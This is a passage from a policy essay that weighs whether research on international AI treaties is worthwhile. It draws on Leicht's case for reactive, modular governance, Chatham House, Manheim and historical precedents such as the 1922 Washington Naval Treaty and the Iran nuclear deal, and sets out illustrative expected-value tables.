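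| What would cheating pay? | A lot: rivals stand still (J) | Less, until the pause in the mid-2030s (J) | Little before a pause, a lot during one (J) | Little before a pause, a lot during one (J) |
| Would others notice in time? | Large sites yes, hidden chips uncertain (E) | Large sites yes, but the equipment is not ready (E) | Uncertain: tests cannot certify safety (E) | Mostly not without access to laboratories (J) |
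| Would anyone punish a cheat? | Small states yes, the two powers doubtful (J) | Yes for an open breach, but with no smaller penalty (J) | Only if the developer's own government agrees (J) | Perhaps against states that need foreign suppliers (J) |
| Would the answers last? | Unlikely for decades (J) | About an even chance for ten years (J) | Unknown until the first pause (J) | Unknown until the first warning (J) |

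## When work on an unlikely treaty is wasted

The halt treaty and Plan A would both need governments to fear AI much more than they do now. A researcher who could spend the next year improving one of them might reasonably ask whether to bother. Stennett suggested that checking proposals against incentives saves effort on those that nobody could enforce. The full argument has four premises:

1. Few people and little money are available for work on AI policy.
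2. Governments will never adopt some of the proposed treaties, or could not enforce them.
3. Researchers can tell now which treaties those are.
4. The people working on them would do more good elsewhere.

Work on a treaty is not wasted just because the treaty is unlikely. Suppose a year of work raises the chance of a treaty from 2% to 3%, and the treaty would be worth 500 units. The work is worth 5 units, more than a project that is certain to succeed but worth only 4. Whether the work is wasted therefore depends on how much it changes the treaty's chances and what the same people would otherwise do.

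### Scarce people and scarce credibility

Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that the AI safety movement has too few capable people, funders and training programmes to take on new work without dropping some of the old. Industry has more resources. According to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 online post, companies met with the European Commission about AI seven times as often as civil society groups did in 2023.

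But people cannot move freely between projects. A treaty lawyer might be of little use in a laboratory that tests models, and might not work on AI at all without a treaty to work on. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, urge international lawyers to start regulating AI, and any who do will add to the supply of talent.

Leicht thinks campaigners' credibility is limited too. If they ask a country to use its influence in Washington to seek limits that benefit the whole world, they seem to put that country's interests second, and its officials may then ignore their advice on other matters. He also says that public talk of using treaties to constrain American companies has made the United States more hostile to any treaty that would constrain them. If he is right, a campaign can do harm as well as waste effort. The objection applies mainly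 to public campaigns, since a technical paper on inspection is unlikely to offend anyone in Washington.

Critics of treaty work disagree about what should replace it. Leicht wants safety advocates to help countries outside the United States and China defend themselves against AI-enabled crime and terrorism, and prepare to lose jobs and income to American AI companies. The post on political will argues that extra effort does more good in advocacy than in research, and that people in AI governance should judge their work by how many minds it changes. Leicht would expect some of that advocacy to backfire. Neither source measures the effect of the work it recommends, so the fourth premise remains a judgement about particular people and projects.

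### Whether anyone can tell in advance

A treaty can be impossible to enforce or merely unwanted by governments. If inspectors cannot detect violations, a change of government will not help. If Martin and Kelly are right that outsiders could audit limits on frontier development, those limits are merely unwanted. An unwanted treaty can become possible much faster than an unenforceable one, which makes its prospects harder to judge.

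Forecasts about cooperation between the United States and China had a mixed record in 2026. On 11 August, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) described the two countries as moving apart. On 8 September, Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank. Two days later, *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) said most people assumed that cooperation with Beijing on frontier risks was impossible. But by the end of the month, the two governments had agreed on the incident channel and what the White House called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

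Predictions about a particular treaty term seem more reliable than predictions about cooperation in general. Anyone who had ruled out all cooperation was wrong within weeks, though a narrower prediction that there would be no pause still held in December. Even the November promise on military AI came with no explanation of how it would work, as Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

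Even a specific prediction can fail over a longer period. In November 1981 President Reagan proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union give up their land-based intermediate-range missiles. Many observers thought he had chosen terms that the Soviet Union was bound to refuse, and at first it did. But the same idea became the core of the 1987 missile treaty. This example was chosen with hindsight, and many rejected proposals stay rejected, but a researcher in 1982 would have struggled to tell whether this one would.

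### Leicht's case for reactive governance

In a March 2025 essay on the early death of international AI governance, Leicht makes the most developed case against work on preventive treaties, which governments would agree to before the most dangerous AI arrives. He thinks many researchers assume that there are terms every government would accept, and that the task is to find them. He expects that no such terms exist, because the main powers' interests diverge too far.

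His other main reason is that governments may change their view of AI during negotiations, as they did with the EU AI Act. Leicht says the law began as a technical measure on consumer products. As AI became more prominent, officials started to treat it as a matter of economic policy, so the compromises they had reached on consumer protection lost their value. AI also began to affect elections, and ministers and heads of government then took over from technical advisers. They had little reason to trust agreements that others had made with different priorities.

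A treaty would face the same problem with many more governments. Negotiators cannot avoid it by choosing the right experts at the start, because nobody knows which effect of AI will alarm governments first. A delegation of security specialists would be poorly prepared if mass unemployment came before a serious attack. Waiting until every government understands AI might solve this, but Leicht concedes that by then it could be much too late.

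He therefore expects governments to react to particular events with narrow deals. A terrorist attack that used AI might lead them to restrict the capability behind it. They might also act to keep superintelligence away from a rogue state, end an arms race that had become too expensive for those leading it, or deal with mass migration caused by economic disruption. National leaders would probably settle the terms at emergency summits, with hastily assembled advisers and little time to build institutions.

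Leicht recommends that countries that often mediate or host negotiations, such as Switzerland, Qatar and India, learn about AI before a crisis so that they can help. Leicht also recommends that researchers have short, modular proposals ready, from which governments can take some clauses and leave the rest. Each clause should use the ordinary language of the field it affects, such as security or labour policy, and still work if few countries join or if countries choose a different method of enforcement.

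Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) broadly agrees, finding that crises can weaken vetoes and concentrate authority, but that the opportunity closes once attention moves on or interest groups recover. It asks for more than Leicht does on drafts, recommending that states agree beforehand on the main obligations, the wording and the general approach to enforcement, and leave the decision to adopt the text for later. This makes the early talks easier because agreeing on a text does not yet bind states to it. But if governments' views change as quickly as Leicht expects, they may reopen those terms when the crisis comes.

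### Washington, Iran and Versailles

Leicht's first historical example is the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty. By his account, countries kept racing to build warships for more than three years after the First World War, despite the cost and the reasonable arguments against it. The treaty became possible only when Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need for more ships.

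The cost of naval construction created the opening for a treaty, but advocacy and detailed preparation also deserve some credit. In December 1920 Senator William Borah called for talks with Britain and Japan on cutting construction. Churches and women's groups campaigned for the idea, and Congress backed it by large majorities the following year. When the conference opened in November 1921, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes surprised the delegates by naming the ships that each country should scrap. His detailed plan helped them move quickly, and they signed a treaty less than three months later. Japan bargained to keep one new battleship, but most of the American plan survived.

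The treaty was also narrow. It did not limit the number of cruisers, which were smaller than battleships, and the navies soon began competing to build those instead. A 1930 treaty closed much of this gap. A narrow agreement can therefore lead to a broader one, although in this case it took eight years.

Leicht considers the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran perhaps the best model for AI. It dealt with one danger from one country, long after everyone understood what nuclear weapons could do. China and Russia supported it, and Iran mostly complied. He rates it far above most other efforts to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, though he acknowledges that it did not last.

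The Iran deal was narrow, but it was too long and detailed for leaders to adopt overnight. It ran to about 159 pages and came 20 months after an interim agreement. The American energy secretary, a physicist, and the head of Iran's atomic energy agency, a nuclear engineer, worked out many of the technical terms together. An AI agreement of similar quality would need the kind of detailed work on inspection that people now do for more ambitious treaties.

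More recent talks with Iran are closer to the crisis diplomacy Leicht describes, but even a war did not lead quickly to detailed terms. After a ceasefire in April 2026, American and Iranian negotiators met in Islamabad for a single long session that ended without an agreement, according to the newsletter Foreign Exchanges. Geddry (2026) recounts in *Release Countermeasures!* that the two countries reached an interim memorandum in June, which was supposed to begin a longer negotiation.

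President Trump signed that memorandum at the Palace of Versailles, where the victors of the First World War had imposed peace terms on Germany in 1919. Leicht uses the earlier treaty as a warning, saying that angry politicians ignored their experts and punished Germany so severely that the treaty contributed to the collapse of its democracy. Historians disagree about how much the treaty was to blame, since German democracy lasted until the Great Depression.

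Preparation did not prevent bad decisions at Versailles. About 150 American experts had been working on the peace terms since 1917, but the leaders could not agree on a total for reparations and left it to a commission, which announced an enormous sum in 1921. A good draft helps only if someone with influence wants to use it, so researchers who prepare for an AI crisis would need to know the officials likely to make the decisions as well as write the clauses.

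### Crises that help and crises that don't

The Chernobyl accident is better evidence for keeping drafts ready. Chatham House says the disaster led to binding agreements that Cold War tensions had blocked. Within five months of the explosion in April 1986, governments adopted one convention on reporting nuclear accidents and another on helping the countries affected. The International Atomic Energy Agency had already written voluntary guidelines on both subjects, which gave negotiators a starting point. But the conventions did not make reactors safer. A convention on the safety of nuclear plants followed only in 1994, and it relied on countries reviewing one another's reports.

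Chatham House's other example of a prepared text, a set of limits on HFCs, did not need a crisis to be adopted. HFCs, the gases that replaced CFCs, do not damage the ozone layer, but they warm the climate. American negotiators and their allies had drafted the limits years before governments added them to the Montreal Protocol in 2016. Governments accepted them after long bargaining over money and deadlines, and gave India and some other hot countries extra time. Supporters got the limits adopted because they kept negotiating and changed the draft.

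COVID-19 killed millions of people but did much less to advance global rules. Governments began work on a pandemic treaty in 2021 and adopted one in 2025 with few firm obligations. Chatham House accepts that not every crisis leads to reform, and that governments are more likely to act if they see the event as a shared threat and have an institution ready to respond. They might not see an AI-enabled cyberattack as a shared threat. If they blamed each other, the attack could speed up the AI race.

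A crisis might also come too late. Governments can learn from a financial crash or a failed power grid, but they may not get a second chance after losing control of a superintelligent system. Leicht's approach works best if AI causes serious but recoverable harm before it causes anything worse. People who don't expect that kind of warning have a stronger reason to keep working on preventive treaties, even if those treaties are unlikely.

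### Can advocacy change the incentives?

Leicht thought in 2025 that a sudden wake-up call was becoming less likely as policymakers got used to AI progress. But by September 2026, as the Atlantic Council noted, AI had reached the top of Trump and Xi's agenda. That month, several world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in the race to superintelligence. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026), responding for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, welcomed their calls but asked for practical solutions. Faster AI progress, the OpenAI incident and warnings from company executives all contributed to the change in leaders' attitudes, so campaigners cannot claim all the credit. But the change is a reason not to treat the incentives of early 2025 as permanent.

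In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht objects that advocacy may produce the wrong policy. The essay discusses a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would stop the construction of data centres in the United States. Leicht thinks a coalition worried about jobs, the environment and large technology companies might pass a national pause and put off the difficult treaty. Chips, money and researchers would then move to other countries, which he considers worse than having no pause.

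In reply, *contra leicht on ai pauses* says Leicht assumes that the political climate will barely change, even though public concern about AI is growing quickly. It predicts that American security officials would oppose a pause that binds only the United States, and that the president would either veto it or seek an international one. Leicht answered that this requires officials strong enough to delay a popular pause but not to stop it. Either outcome is possible, and nobody has tested these predictions.

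The dispute also exposes a problem with modular texts, which let governments adopt some provisions without others. A duty to report AI accidents is useful on its own, but a cap that binds only one leading country may not be. Drafters should therefore put provisions that depend on each other into a single module, so that governments cannot adopt half of a pause if that would be worse than none.

### When pessimism causes the failure

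Calling a treaty impossible can help make it so, as Stennett warned. In the earlier stag hunt, a country would hold back only if it was at least 50% confident that its rival would too. Suppose confident predictions of failure lower that confidence from 55% to 45%. The country will now race, and its rival may cite that decision as proof that the predictions were right. Bessent's remark that the Chinese would not pause could have this effect if American officials believed it without asking what China would accept.

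Pessimism does no such damage in a prisoners' dilemma, because each country would race even if it trusted the other. The warning about self-fulfilling predictions is therefore strongest if both governments already prefer mutual restraint. Leicht made a similar point in his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*, less than three weeks before he published his case against preventive treaties. He called the treatment of AI as a national security matter a self-fulfilling prophecy and denied that it was inevitable. A critic could say the same about his forecast for treaties, although a researcher who sees a real obstacle still has to report it.

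### What drafts contribute to negotiations

The policy researcher David Manheim argues that governments can start negotiating a global AI treaty before anyone has settled what it should say, so he does not see the missing text as a reason to give up. He thinks governments first need a clear shared goal, which means agreeing that the danger is real and that they could verify and enforce limits. They can then work out the rules during the talks or even after signing. He blames the pandemic treaty's weakness on the lack of a shared goal, because some governments wanted fairer access to vaccines while others cared more about supply chains or national health systems.

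Manheim's preferred comparison is nuclear arms control, in which governments dealt with tests, the spread of weapons and the size of arsenals in separate treaties over several decades. But his account of how it began shows that a shared goal is not enough. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union answered with its own plan to ban them. The Americans wanted controls in place before they gave up their bombs, while the Soviets wanted the bombs destroyed first. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons came 22 years later. Manheim says the world was lucky that nuclear weapons developed slowly enough to allow this, and AI may develop too quickly.

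He also doubts that outsiders' drafts, including MIRI's, will determine the contents of any eventual treaty. The naval conference is partial evidence for his view, since the plan that shaped the 1922 treaty came from a government. An outside draft can still help by exposing technical problems early. MIRI's researchers had to decide how small a group of chips a treaty should cover, which showed how many universities and small companies the rules would affect. Officials can use such findings even if they reject the treaty.

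Several complete draft treaties already exist. If Manheim is right, the lack of a finished text is a poor excuse for refusing to negotiate, but another draft is unlikely to persuade governments to start. The next draft will be much less useful than the first unless it solves a problem that the others left open.

### A comprehensive draft and a modular one

A draft's expected value is the chance that an opening comes, times the chance that the text still fits, times its value if governments adopt it. The example below uses invented numbers and assumes that both drafts take the same amount of work.

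| Draft | Chance of an opening | Chance the text still fits | Value if adopted | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | 5% | 20% | 100 | 1.0 |
| Modular | 40% | 50% | 8 | 1.6 |

The modular draft is better under these assumptions, although the comprehensive one would do more than 12 times as much good if governments adopted it. The next table shows how the ranking changes under other assumptions.

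| Change | Comprehensive | Modular |
|---|---|---|
| Both openings become twice as likely | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| Only the comprehensive opening becomes twice as likely | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Regular updates raise the comprehensive text's fit to 40% | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Half of the crises that would suit the modular text come too late | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Governments can reuse a chapter of the comprehensive text in narrow deals | 1.8 | 1.6 |

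If a general rise in concern about AI makes both openings more likely in the same proportion, the ranking doesn't change. The comprehensive draft moves ahead if the probability of its own opening rises above 8%, or if its chance of still fitting rises above 32%. Researchers have little control over the first probability but can raise the second by revising the text.

The last row assumes that the reusable chapter is worth 4 in a narrow deal and has the same chances as the modular text. These assumptions, which a good chapter on inspection might meet, add 0.8 to the value of the comprehensive draft. They make the choice between the two approaches less stark, because a researcher can write a comprehensive treaty in parts that also work separately.

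The calculation leaves out harm and effort. If a module were worth −8 because it stopped only one country, its expected value would be −1.6, and a higher chance of adoption would lower it further. A comprehensive draft that took twice as long would have to be worth twice as much to justify the work.

### Work that survives a change in incentives

Researchers do not need to predict which opening will come if their work would be useful in several. The table ranks some kinds of work roughly by how well they keep their value. The ratings are judgements.

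| Work | If governments' incentives stay the same | If governments come to want strict limits |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts between officials and between scientists | Useful for handling accidents | Useful for starting negotiations |
| Government teams that test and monitor AI | Useful for national security | Needed to judge what to limit |
| Inspection methods that expose few secrets | Some use in tracing chips and checking national rules | Essential, and slow to develop |
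| Modular clauses | Useful after a suitable crisis | Useful as parts of a larger treaty |
| Advocacy for strict limits | May change incentives or provoke opposition | Still useful for winning votes in legislatures |
| Complete treaty texts | Little use apart from reusable parts | Very useful if up to date |

Contacts between American and Chinese scientists have already survived one political change. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) finds that joint research on AI governance increased during Trump's second term while official policy cooperation broke down. The work included a shared glossary of AI terms from the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University. A glossary does not restrain anyone, but it might have helped at the 2024 talks in Geneva, where the two sides expected different conversations, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

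Teams that monitor AI also appeal to governments with no interest in a treaty. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* notes that such teams can help officials spot technological trends and defend against foreign threats. The same officials could later help to negotiate limits. Chatham House saw an opportunity for such preparation after the release of Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking skills. Its *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) urged middle powers to strengthen the network they already use to share information about AI risks, because that network was not designed for political action.

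Research on inspection methods is the easiest treaty work to defend as worthwhile. It may take years, so governments can't count on getting it done once a crisis begins, and a method that exposes fewer secrets would make an agreement more attractive. The hardest work to defend is drafting another complete treaty with fixed compute thresholds for governments that reject its purpose. Those thresholds will soon be out of date as algorithms improve. A drafter who writes one anyway could explain how each threshold follows from the capability it is meant to prevent, so that officials can update it years later.
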